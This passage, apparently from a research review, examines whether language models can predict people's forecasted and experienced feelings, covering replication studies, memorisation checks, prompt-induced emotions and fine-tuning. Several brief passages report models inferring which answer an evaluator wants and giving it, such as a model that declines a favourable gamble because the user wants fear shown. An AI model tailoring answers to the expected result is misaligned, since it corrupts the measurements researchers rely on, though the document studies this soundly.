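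However, everyone in the comparison made the forecast after the event had happened. A woman who is already widowed knows how the first months feel, unlike someone imagining widowhood. The forecasts therefore test whether people foresee their adaptation, but not whether they foresee the initial shock. An unemployed man may also mispredict his satisfaction in five years because he didn't expect to find work, which is a mistake about the labour market rather than his feelings. A model given the same survey answers would have to guess whether he would find work too. Telling it that he had found work would make its task easier than his.

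### Comparing a model with both numbers

A fair test of a model therefore needs *F*, *E* and *M* (the human forecast, the experienced reaction and the model prediction) for the same event. All three have to answer the same question, on the same scale, about the same point in time. The forecasters should also work from the description that the model gets and, like the model, predict somebody else's feelings. A simple index then expresses how far the model has moved from the human forecast towards the experienced reaction:

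*c = (M − F) ÷ (E − F)*

Suppose people expect someone to rate her happiness at 2 out of 10 a month after being made redundant, but she and others like her report 5 on average. As an illustration, and not an established measure, a model's forecast can be scored as 1 minus the share of this human error that it reproduces. A forecast of 2 would score 0 because it is the same as people's forecast, and a forecast of 5 would score 1 because it matches the experienced reaction exactly.

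| Model prediction (*M*) | *c* | What the model did with the human error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.33 | Exaggerated it |
| 2.6 | 0.2 | Mostly reproduced it |
| 4.7 | 0.9 | Mostly corrected it |
| 6.5 | 1.5 | Overcorrected it |

A prediction of 6.5 is as far from the experienced reaction as one of 3.5, which would give a *c* of 0.5. The index measures the model's error relative to the human error, so researchers also need to report *M − E* to show the size of the model's error.

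The exam study shows why the question has to match. Suppose a model predicts 5.4 for a student with a disappointing grade. Its *c* is 0.5 when measured against the students who rated their happiness in general in the usual way, so it seems to have corrected half of the error. Its *c* is 0 against those who answered the two extra questions first, because they also forecast 5.4, and −3.5 against students' feelings about the grade itself.

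That last figure is meaningless because the students predicted their feelings about the grade almost correctly. When *F* and *E* are close, the index divides by a number near zero. If *F* is 5.0, *E* is 5.2 and *M* is 5.5, then *c* is 2.5. If a new sample of people reported 4.9 instead of 5.2, *c* would be −5, even though the model's prediction had not changed.

This would happen often. *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?* compared people's forecasts for scheduled activities with how they felt while doing them. The forecast was within half a scale point of the experienced feeling in 62 per cent of cases for positive feelings and 71 per cent for negative feelings. When the two are this close, it is better to report *M − F* and *M − E* separately.

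A model can also look better than it is when tested on a single event. One that answered 5 to every question would get a perfect *c* of 1 in the redundancy example. But if people expect a promotion to leave someone at 9 and she reports 7, the same answer gives a *c* of 2, a large overcorrection. A test therefore needs both good and bad events, including some whose effects people forecast correctly or underestimate.

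Averaging *c* across events would give too much influence to those where *F* and *E* nearly coincide. Researchers could instead calculate one value for the whole set:

*c = sum of (M − F)(E − F) ÷ sum of (E − F)²*

This method gives the most weight to the events that people mispredicted most. But the human forecast, *F*, appears in both differences, so random error in it pushes the result towards 1. With few forecasters, a model that only copied people could seem to correct their errors.

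### Keeping remembered results out of the test

The tenure study's published values for both *F* and *E* can be used to test a model, but a model that had memorised the paper would get an index close to 1 without predicting anything. Researchers who use models to repeat published experiments face the same problem.

Changing a study's details can help detect whether a model is relying on memory. A researcher could move the Texas professors to an invented university, replace the seven-point scale with one from 0 to 100, and reword the question without changing its meaning. These changes should have little effect on how professors feel after being denied tenure. If the model's predictions were accurate for the original study but moved towards the human forecast in the disguised version, the model probably relied on memory for the original. However, accurate predictions for the disguised version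 would not rule out memory, because the model may still recognise a story about professors being denied tenure.

Larger changes make the study harder to recognise, but they also change the right answer. If the professors become bakers who have to move their shops, the published result no longer applies, because bakers may not recover as professors do. The researcher would have to find real bakers, collect forecasts from people who read about the move, and ask the bakers how they feel after moving. This is slow and expensive, but it provides all three numbers, and there is no published result that the model could have memorised.

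An easier option is to test models on studies published after their training text ends. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, published in May 2026, examined how accurately people predicted their emotional reactions to the election and changes in their lasting psychological traits. A model trained only on earlier text can't have memorised the paper. But if that text runs past November 2024, it includes the election result and many people's descriptions of how they felt about it, which participants didn't have when they made their predictions. A fairer comparison would use a model whose training text ends before the vote, or collect both people's and a model's predictions before the next election.

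Popular books and psychology textbooks teach that people overestimate their reactions, and a model may also have learned this general lesson without memorizing any particular study. It could then make every forecast milder and do well on the classic examples. But it would do badly where people are already accurate, as with students' feelings about their grades, or where they expect too little, as with conversations with strangers. Including such cases would show whether a model corrects only the forecasts that need it.

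## What silicon-sampling replications show

Since 2024, researchers have rerun more than two hundred published experiments with language models in place of the participants. These replications cover far more topics than the studies of gambles and life satisfaction, and some used experiments whose results the models could not have memorised. However, they mostly measure how answers differ between two versions of a questionnaire, not how a forecast differs from an experience.

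### How a simulated experiment works

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, describe the usual prompt. It contains a persona, such as an American woman over 40, followed by the material that participants saw and the questions they answered. The researcher writes one version for each condition of the original experiment, collects answers to each, and subtracts one average from the other:

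*simulated effect = mean model answer in the treatment condition − mean model answer in the control condition*

Researchers usually count a finding as replicated if the simulated effect is statistically reliable and goes in the same direction as the original.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, simulated an experiment on political news. In the original, 522 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw only the headlines, and the other also saw a label from an AI system, such as "Unverified" or "Accurate". For each human rating, Hoq and Weninger created a prompt with the participant's politics, other personal details where available, the headline, and the label if they had seen one. Three models each answered every prompt with a single whole number.

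| | Variation in ratings explained by the labels | Gap between headlines favouring the person's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | about 0 |

The labels had a reliable effect on all three models, so all three replicated the main finding. But by this measure the labels affected Llama's ratings over 50 times as much as people's, and Llama did not favour headlines from the persona's own side. Reporting only that the main finding replicated would hide both problems.

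### Seventy survey experiments

In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a much larger test in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond to each experiment's messages and questions.

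The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of .85. The correlation remained high for experiments that were unpublished and not online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so memorised results cannot explain it.

GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. If a message raised support for a policy by 3 points out of 100, GPT-4 would typically predict 6. It could still predict which of two messages would work better. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but GPT-4 did about as well on these as the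 pooled forecasts of experts.

In the main set, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who had predicted the same effects. Averaging the two sources gave better predictions than either alone, which provides a clue about whether GPT-4 was copying people's errors. For two equally accurate forecasts:

*error variance of the average = v × (1 + r) ÷ 2*

*v* is the error variance of each forecast and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If GPT-4 had made exactly the same errors as people, *r* would be 1 and averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error. So GPT-4's errors differed at least partly from people's. But a pool of forecasters also makes chance errors because it has a limited number of people. Including GPT-4's forecasts could have reduced these chance errors even if GPT-4 shared people's deeper misconceptions.

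This comparison includes a human forecast, a model prediction and a real result for the same effect, as the index *c* requires. But a correlation doesn't show how large the forecasts were. GPT-4 reproduced people's exaggeration if they also expected effects twice as large as the real ones, but added its own if they expected effects of about the right size.

Models can also forecast an experiment's results directly, without simulating its participants. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated .89 with the real effects, compared with .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was .07, so one model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed, even if it comes from the same company.

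### Experiments about imagined situations

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from leading social science journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. These were scenario experiments, in which participants read about an invented situation and answered questions about it. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the team chose them because participants didn't need personal experience of the situations. The models sometimes gave identical answers run after run, so the team added explanations to the materials and set constraints to simulate a more varied group of people.

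In the latest version of the paper, the three models replicated 73 to 81 per cent of main effects, such as the effect of a manager's rudeness on employees' loyalty. They replicated 46 to 63 per cent of interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when rudeness reduces loyalty more among new employees.

Interactions matter in forecasting research. The timetable exercise lowered football fans' predictions by 1.35 points but their later reports by only 0.40. The claim that the exercise reduces focalism depends on the difference between these effects, which is an interaction between doing the exercise and being a forecaster. A model could replicate the effect on predictions without showing that the exercise affects experience less.

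Models did even worse with interactions in *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers 133 findings from media research. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) but only 27 per cent of interactions. Some of those failures may not be due to the models, because interactions are also harder to replicate with people. They require larger samples, and the published ones are more likely to be flukes.

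Cui and colleagues' models also produced significant effects in 68 to 83 per cent of the cases where the original study had reported none. Some of the original studies may have missed a real effect because their samples were too small. But a model that produces effects this often would be poor at identifying changes in a situation that don't affect people's feelings.

Replication rates were much lower for sensitive subjects such as race and gender. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives one example from the study in which the rate for main effects fell from 77 to 42 per cent. Li told Tsinghua that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when prompted to ignore social norms. If they do the same with feelings, a simulated daughter might report grief after the death of a cruel parent when many real daughters would report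 relief.

### Why the effects are too large

On the standard measure that Cui and colleagues used, Fisher's z, the models' effects were about two to three times as large as people's. Compression could produce much of this, because such measures compare the difference between conditions with the spread of answers within them. The simplest version is:

*standardised effect = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation within each condition*

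In Powdthavee's survey study, people's life satisfaction had an average spread of 2.17 points within an income group, while Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had a spread of 0.90. If a treatment raised average life satisfaction by half a point and Claude predicted that change perfectly, the standardised effect would still be 0.23 for people and 0.56 for Claude, or 2.4 times as large. Li gave Tsinghua much the same explanation, saying that a model remains essentially the same each time researchers call it, so its answers vary less within each group.

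He also mentioned that human participants have other things on their minds. That could also increase the difference between averages. Someone filling in a survey may skim the message while thinking about dinner, but for a model the message is a large part of the prompt. This resembles focalism, although the model may be reacting more strongly to the message without forecasting how much attention a person would pay.

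GPT-5.2's response to the headline labels was close to the human one, so the exaggeration isn't inevitable. But this was one experiment, and the effect in humans was very small, so it doesn't establish that newer models have stopped exaggerating in general.

### Matching forecasters or matching experiencers

A successful replication means different things depending on whether the human participants predicted their reactions or reported them. In a scenario experiment, participants might imagine losing their jobs and say how they would feel. A model that matches their answers has reproduced their forecasts, including any errors. In a survey experiment, participants read a real message and report what they think straight afterwards. A model that matches those answers has accurately predicted real reactions, though usually opinions or intentions rather than feelings.

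Cui and colleagues' replication rates therefore show that models can predict many of the reactions people expect to have, but not whether they can predict how people would actually react. If people had already exaggerated the reactions they imagined, a model that exaggerated them further would be even further from their actual reactions.

The tenure study shows how much the choice of participants can matter. These are the averages for the first five years after the decision:

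| | Forecast by assistant professors | Reported by people who had been through it |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness after getting tenure | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Happiness after being denied tenure | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Difference between the outcomes | 2.48 | 0.53 |

A model that predicted a difference of 2.48 would match the forecasters' answers perfectly and overstate the real difference almost fivefold. So copying people's forecasts can produce exaggerated effects like those in the simulated replications. But overstated effects are not by themselves evidence of impact bias, because a model can exaggerate the difference between conditions for many other reasons, and the replications don't compare a forecast with an experience of the same event.

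A model can also show impact bias without overstating the difference between conditions. If its predictions of distress are 2 points too high for each of two kinds of bad news, the predicted difference between them is still correct, and a replication would count as a complete success.

A more direct test would simulate a forecasting experiment itself, with some personas predicting their feelings and others reporting them. The 1.29-point gap found in humans after a refusal should then reappear between the two sets of answers. No one appears to have published such a replication of any affective forecasting experiment, including the tenure and football studies, and without one there is no evidence that models can simulate both the predictions and the reported feelings.

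Some related evidence suggests that models may answer like forecasters. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Wang and others in which models answered questions as members of particular groups, including questions about what it is like to belong to the group. The models' answers were more similar to what outsiders expected members to write than to what members wrote. Healthy people are also outsiders when they guess how happy chronically ill people are. But Wang's comparison measured how similar the texts were, not whether the models expected stronger feelings than people reported.

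### A change of one letter

Schröder and colleagues doubt that models simulate participants at all. They argue that models learn to respond similarly to similar text, so there is little reason to expect them to answer as people would when a small change in wording changes the meaning. This would be a problem for new experiments, which usually ask something that people have not been asked before.

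They tested the argument on 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour from earlier research, along with reworded versions. In one description, somebody cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, which the reworded version changes to "to shave him". 374 Americans and four models rated either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The instructions included a note that surprising words were not mistakes.

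Rewording the 30 descriptions moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o mini and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. People's rating of cutting off the beard rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o mini rated both at about 3.8.

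The other two models did better. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, and those of Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on answers from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. But all four models' ratings correlated less with people's ratings for the reworded descriptions (between .46 and .64) than for the originals (at least .97).

These models are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may distinguish shaming from shaving. The result also conflicts with Ashokkumar's finding that GPT-4 predicted unpublished experiments well. Though new to GPT-4, many of those experiments may have used familiar kinds of messages and questions, whereas Schröder and colleagues deliberately wrote descriptions in which familiar words had an unfamiliar meaning.

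The forecasting question "How will you feel if they refuse you tenure?" and the experience question "How do you feel now that they have refused you tenure?" also differ by only a few words, but people's answers to them differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale. A model that responds mainly to the words *refuse* and *tenure* would answer both questions alike.

### When a simulation can replace people

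Hullman and colleagues ask what researchers would need to know before relying on simulated answers alone. Researchers often show that a model matches people in one experiment, then trust it in a similar one. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and others to show why this is not enough.

The model may have trained on the first experiment but not the second, in which case its success on the first won't carry over. This is hard to rule out because companies rarely publish the training text of their best models. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants. Only the work by Hewitt and Ashokkumar had compared model predictions for new experiments with human predictions of the same results.

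The other problem is that small errors can ruin a comparison when they differ between the groups being compared, even if the model has never encountered either experiment. Suppose a model predicts a happiness of 4.0 both for assistant professors imagining a refusal and for professors living with one. The prediction is 0.58 too high for the first group and 0.71 too low for the second. Together these errors erase the impact bias of 1.29 points, though each might seem acceptable on a seven-point scale. Hullman and colleagues give a similar example from a study of text labels, where the model was right 90 per cent of the time, yet using its labels in a regression biased the result by roughly 30 per cent.

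Models may still be useful for choosing which experiments to run. A psychologist looking for an exercise that improves people's forecasts could simulate fifty and try the best three on people. The simulations could mislead the psychologist, because most such exercises have small effects or none, and models tend to show effects where people show none. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

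### Adding some human answers

Schröder and colleagues mention an obvious objection to checking every simulation against people: once researchers have collected the human answers, they could simply use those. Hullman and colleagues respond that a small human sample can be combined with a larger simulated one. For an average, one such method works like this:

*corrected average = H − λ × (M₁ − M₂)*

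*H* is the average answer of the people in the sample. *M₁* is the model's average prediction for the same people, and *M₂* is its average prediction for a much larger group from the same population. Researchers choose λ, the weight given to the model's predictions, to make the result as precise as possible.

Suppose 200 bakers who have moved their shops rate their happiness at 5.0 on average. A model predicts an average of 4.0 for them and 4.2 for 5,000 other bakers who have moved. With λ at 1, the corrected average is 5.0 − (4.0 − 4.2) = 5.2. The model predicts a full point too low, but this error cancels out because it affects both predicted averages. The correction reflects only the model's prediction that the 200 bakers are 0.2 points less happy than the others.

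So far the benefit has been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was as precise as one from at most 11,275 people, a gain of about 13 per cent. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 per cent. With far more predictions than people and the best choice of λ, the formula for a simple average is roughly:

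*equivalent number of people = actual number of people ÷ (1 − r²)*

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. A gain of 13 or 14 per cent corresponds to an *r* of about .35. The .85 in Hewitt and Ashokkumar's work cannot go into this formula, because it describes how well GPT-4 predicted differences between group averages, which is much easier than predicting what one baker will answer. Using it would wrongly make 200 people worth about 720.

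More information about each person might help. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations by Park and others, based on long interviews with about 1,000 people. The simulations predicted those people's answers to a national survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a newer study in which such digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they represented.

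van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, compare several ways of combining the two sources, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. For research on feelings, it also matters which people the budget pays for. If the 200 people had only read about bakers who moved their shops, the same correction would give a more precise estimate of how happy people expect those bakers to be.

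## Whether context and emotional state change the prediction

If a model rated everyone one point too happy, researchers could subtract a point from its answers, but this wouldn't work if the error depended on what else was in the prompt. People's errors do change with context. A timetable made the football fans' forecasts more moderate, and exercise changed what gym users thought would trouble the hikers.

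At least one error in models looks fixed. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), people and several versions of language models rated their happiness during a task with gains and losses. The researchers fitted the ratings with an equation of this form:

*happiness = baseline + effect of certain rewards + effect of expected values + effect of surprises*

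A surprise is the difference between a result and its expected value, and all three effects fade with time. Both models and people gave higher ratings after gains than after losses, and expected value affected the two groups' ratings about equally. But every version of the models had a higher baseline than people, and the versions did not differ reliably from one another. Researchers could easily subtract this error, though it may be specific to this task. In the money studies, for example, models' ratings changed a lot when they saw several amounts together.

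### Reminding forecasters of the rest of the week

The timetable exercise, in which fans planned an ordinary day before forecasting their feelings, is the best-known remedy for focalism. In another study, Wilson and colleagues recruited 88 fans at two rival universities and gave some of them the exercise. It did not reliably change how those fans expected to feel right after the game, but they predicted less extreme feelings for the next three days and expected to think about the game less.

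Wilson and colleagues asked 73 students to imagine an accident in space that killed several astronauts. Listing only neutral activities, such as cooking, moderated the students' forecasts as much as listing a mix of good, bad and neutral ones. The students apparently expected daily life to distract them from the accident rather than offset their sadness with happier feelings.

Hoerger, Quirk and colleagues (2010), in *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, tested a similar exercise by comparing people's predictions with what they later felt. Before the 2004 US presidential election, half of 57 students spent three minutes listing what they did on a typical weekday. Supporters of John Kerry, who lost, were asked to predict how they would feel two weeks after a defeat. Those who made no list expected to be 2.61 points below their starting level and later reported being 0.94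 below. Those who made a list expected to be 0.89 below and reported being 0.63 below. Supporters of George W. Bush had no reliable bias even without the list, and making one had little effect on them.

A prompt that names a single event leaves out the rest of the person's day, which puts a model in the same position as a student without a list. Suppose a user tells a model only that a baker has to move her shop across town, and asks how happy she will be next Thursday. The prompt leaves out her early start, her dentist's appointment and her sister's visit. Adding her age and politics wouldn't help much, because they don't describe how she will spend the day. Training could make the problem worse, since text that begins with an event usually continues with more about it.

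Prompts that compare two options may cause a related error. Coleman describes a study of students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories. They expected the buildings to affect their happiness more than the social life would, although they said social life mattered more when asked directly. The social life was similar across dormitories that otherwise differed a lot as buildings. A prompt that describes two flats or two jobs mainly by their differences could lead a model to give those differences too much weight.

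### Testing the timetable on a model

A longer prompt might change a model's prediction regardless of what the extra text is about. The human studies raise a similar doubt, because the people who did not do the exercise made their forecasts without doing another task first.

In *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2009) tested whether other tasks work as well. They asked students in London to recall a decision they regretted and then rate their regret from 1 to 5. Before giving the rating, some listed other things that had been happening at the time of the decision, and others solved simple anagrams. In a further experiment, some of the students also rated their moods before and after recalling the decision.

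| Task before rating regret | Average regret, first comparison | Average regret, second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.31 | 4.14 |
| Rating moods only | – | 2.91 |
| Listing other events | 3.69 | 2.52 (also rated moods) |
| Solving anagrams | 3.59 | 3.00 (also rated moods) |

The anagrams reduced regret about as much as the list did, so Sevdalis and Harvey concluded that any mental task can interfere with judging a feeling. But they asked about past decisions and had no record of how people felt at the time, so lower ratings weren't necessarily more accurate. Hoerger and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation. If forecasts depend on how much people can hold in mind, their accuracy should correlate with working memory, but among Kerry supporters the correlation was zero. Those who listed more activities tended to make better forecasts, although with 19 people this trend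 was not reliable.

A test of a model therefore needs a control task about as long as the timetable. All three versions below would end with the same question: "The baker has just learned that she must move her shop across town. How happy will she be in general next Thursday, from 1 (not happy) to 9 (very happy)?"

| Version | Text before the question |
|---|---|
| Event only | None |
| Timetable | "Estimate how many hours a baker will spend next Thursday on each of these: baking, serving customers, cleaning, driving, cooking, eating, shopping, reading, watching television and talking to friends. Then write down what she will be doing in each of the 24 hours." |
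| Control | "Estimate how many grams each of these weighs: a fork, a brick, a plum, a candle, a football, a hammer, a notebook, a teapot, a hat and a boot. Then write down next Thursday's temperature in Oslo in each of the 24 hours." |

The effect of thinking about the baker's day is then:

*timetable effect = prediction after the timetable − prediction after the control task*

Suppose the model predicts 3.0 from the event alone, 3.4 after the control task and 4.6 after the timetable. Doing any task accounts for 0.4 of the 1.6-point increase, so the timetable itself adds 1.2 points. Researchers would have to ask real bakers to find out whether 4.6 is more accurate.

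Two more tests would make the result easier to interpret. One is to give the model good news, such as a prize for the baker's bread. If the timetable made its prediction less positive, the timetable wouldn't simply be making every answer happier. The other is to vary how long after the news the prediction is for. If the model is allowing for distraction, the timetable should change its prediction little for the first few minutes, as with the football fans, and more for later days.

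A model may also recognise the exercise from psychology papers. Wilson and colleagues asked participants in one study to choose the purpose of the timetable from five options, and nobody chose the right one. A model trained on the paper might do better, and give a milder prediction to match what the researchers expect. To make the purpose less obvious, researchers could put the dentist's appointment and the sister's visit into the description of the baker, and compare that with an equally long description of her shop's history. No one appears to have published either test.

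### An empathy gap without hunger or pain

The gym users judged the hikers partly by their own thirst. A model has no thirst, so it can't make the same mistake for the same reason. Giving a model something like a bodily state isn't straightforward. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected pain states into language models, and the models did not report them.

Models have internal representations of emotion concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic researchers who found 171 of them in Claude, including frustration and desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and affect what Claude writes. But emotions also change what people and animals pay attention to, how fast they decide and what they want. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's representations have not been shown to do this,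 which makes them a poor substitute for the heated states involved in the empathy gap.

A model could still learn the gap from text. People in severe pain rarely write about it, so most descriptions of pain come from people who are no longer in pain or have only imagined it. If those writers underestimate how much pain changes what people want, a model trained on their descriptions probably will too. It might also predict, like the students who only imagined the offer, that many students would dance in front of an audience for five dollars.

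This copied gap would differ from the human one because the model would give the same answer until something in the prompt changed it. A researcher could put a vivid account of a stranger's thirst before the question about the hikers, and use an equally long account of a quiet afternoon as a control. If the account of thirst changed the answer, the model would be responding to context in a way that resembles projection. As a further check, the researcher could give the hikers opposing political views, which stops people from projecting their own thirst.

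### Making a model write as if sad or afraid

In June 2026, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues published a study of six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used standard text prompts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress, according to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026). WBRZ's *Friday Health Report* (2026) reports that most of the models then rated these states higher on a scale from 0 to 100. A breathing exercise, also given as text, lowered the ratings.

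The researchers also looked for the biases that go with such states in people. After a prompt that induced sadness, a model completed sentences more negatively, as people with depression tend to do. This is the result closest to an empathy gap, because a state induced by one text affected the model's answers to another. But completing a sentence isn't the same as predicting how somebody else will feel, and the researchers measured this bias in only one model.

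Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026) reports two outside experts' reactions. Héctor Aceituno Cea, a neurosurgeon, praised the study's design, particularly a neutral condition that lowered the ratings much less than the breathing exercise did. But he noted that sadness, anger and disgust stayed above their starting levels, and that five runs per condition were too few to support some of the striking percentages. Alba María Mármol Romero, who researches AI and mental health at the University of Jaén, said that small changes in wording can make such models give completely different answers.

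Both experts also doubted that the ratings measure an emotional state. Mármol Romero pointed out that models tend to infer which answer the evaluator wants. A model given a frightening story and then an anxiety questionnaire can easily work out which answers are expected. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to help write the prompts. An earlier study has the same weakness. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its starting level.

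The sentence completions are harder to dismiss than questionnaire answers because the purpose of the task is less obvious. However, sad text is usually followed by more sad text, so a model trained to continue text might produce the same bias without any lasting emotional state. The cause may not matter in practice. Aceituno Cea warned that if distressing content makes a model's output more negative, anyone using the model to support people's mental health should take that into account.

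### Fear and choice in reasoning models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of giving a model an emotion. One puts the emotion in the prompt, as a persona or a short story. The other adds a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Most of the tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers.

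Without an added emotion, Qwen3 chose between gambles and certain amounts almost exactly by expected value. When the prompt described fear, the model almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more than the certain amount. When the prompt described anger, the model gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less. Fear and anger push people in the same directions, but psychological theory predicts that frightened people still respond to how much they could win. Changing the model's activations instead of the prompt had smaller and less reliable effects, but under fear the model still gambled more as the potential gain grew.

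The models' written reasoning supports the objection that they recognise what the researcher wants. Tak and colleagues give the example of a prompted model that calculates that it should gamble, then decides not to because the user wants it to show fear. They compare this to applying a theory of how frightened people behave, and suggest that changing the model's activations is more like simulating the emotion.

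The prompted model also erred in the opposite direction from the human empathy gap, because it overstated how much fear changes choices. This may be partly because the prompt names the emotion. Liu and colleagues note that making an emotion explicit also strengthens its influence on people, who punish unfairness more when they express their anger. But Tak and colleagues tested choices and judgements made in an emotional state, not predictions of how anyone would feel. A better test of the gap would be to ask the model how often a frightened person would gamble and compare its answer with real choices.

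### Instructions and repeated estimates

The simplest way to correct a bias is to tell the model to avoid it. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tried this with 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on classic questions about economic decisions and probabilities. They added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. This increased rational answers by 4.3 per cent on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and by 3.3 per cent on questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability.

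Bini and colleagues then gave the model more help with three questions about risk. One version set out a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, and another summarised the research on human biases and told the model to avoid them. Neither worked better than the single sentence. Describing impact bias in a prompt may therefore do little to correct a prediction, although they did not ask about feelings.

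Facts about the answer may be more useful than warnings about a bias, as they were for Claude's predictions of life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa. For the baker, that would mean adding the average happiness of others who have moved their shops. But accurate information doesn't always help. Bini and colleagues found that large models made more biased forecasts of the next number in a series when given more detail about how the series was generated.

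Another approach is to ask for several estimates and average them, which can improve people's accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this in autumn 2026 on models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2 per cent, and the weighted average of its five estimates was 1.925 per cent.

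The main experiments supported 11 of 45 predictions that Jhang had preregistered. Only one of those effects was larger than the minimum he had set for an effect to matter, and it was an increase in error. In a later experiment, asking for weights as well as estimates increased the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights to average the same five estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

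Jhang tested probabilities and factual quantities, not feelings. Focalism would probably be even harder to correct this way, because five estimates of the baker's happiness could all leave out the rest of her week.

### Training on participants' answers

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which changes the model itself rather than the prompt. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model was a version of Qwen2.5-14B. For experiments it had not been trained on, its predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of people's answers than the original model's, and 15 per cent closer than GPT-4o's.

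The improvement was 71 per cent when the model had trained on some conditions of an experiment and had to predict the others. A psychologist who had already tested two versions of the timetable on people could use this approach to predict the effect of a third. However, Kolluri and colleagues report the overall improvement across the many kinds of answers in SocSci210, without a separate result for predicted feelings.

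Fine-tuning could also make a model's predictions of feelings worse if it trains the model to match people's forecasts. For example, a model trained on how participants said they would feel if they lost a job would also learn their impact bias. To correct the bias, the training examples would need to include what people reported after the event. Such data are scarce; in 2010, Hoerger and colleagues reported that only 14 of more than 70 forecasting studies had properly collected both forecasts and later reports from the same people.

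## How well models predict real users' satisfaction and harm

Psychologists rarely manage to collect both forecasts and later reports from the same people, but AI developers can easily get the reports by asking users at the end of a conversation how satisfied they are. These ratings record a reaction within minutes of the experience, and AI feedback is often meant to predict them.

A model could be good at simulating what users write but bad at predicting how satisfied they are, or the reverse. For example, a customer whose parcel is late may type "ok thanks" to a chatbot and then give it one star. A simulated user has to produce the message, while a judge has to predict the rating.

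### Customers who stay polite

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play customers of an airline or an online shop. Each person followed a written description of what the customer wanted, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and chatted with a service agent run by GPT-5.2. Then 31 models played the same customers in the same 165 tasks.

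One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode. In the same role, GPT-4o answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent. Across all the tasks, 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. People used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 15 per cent of their messages, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o.

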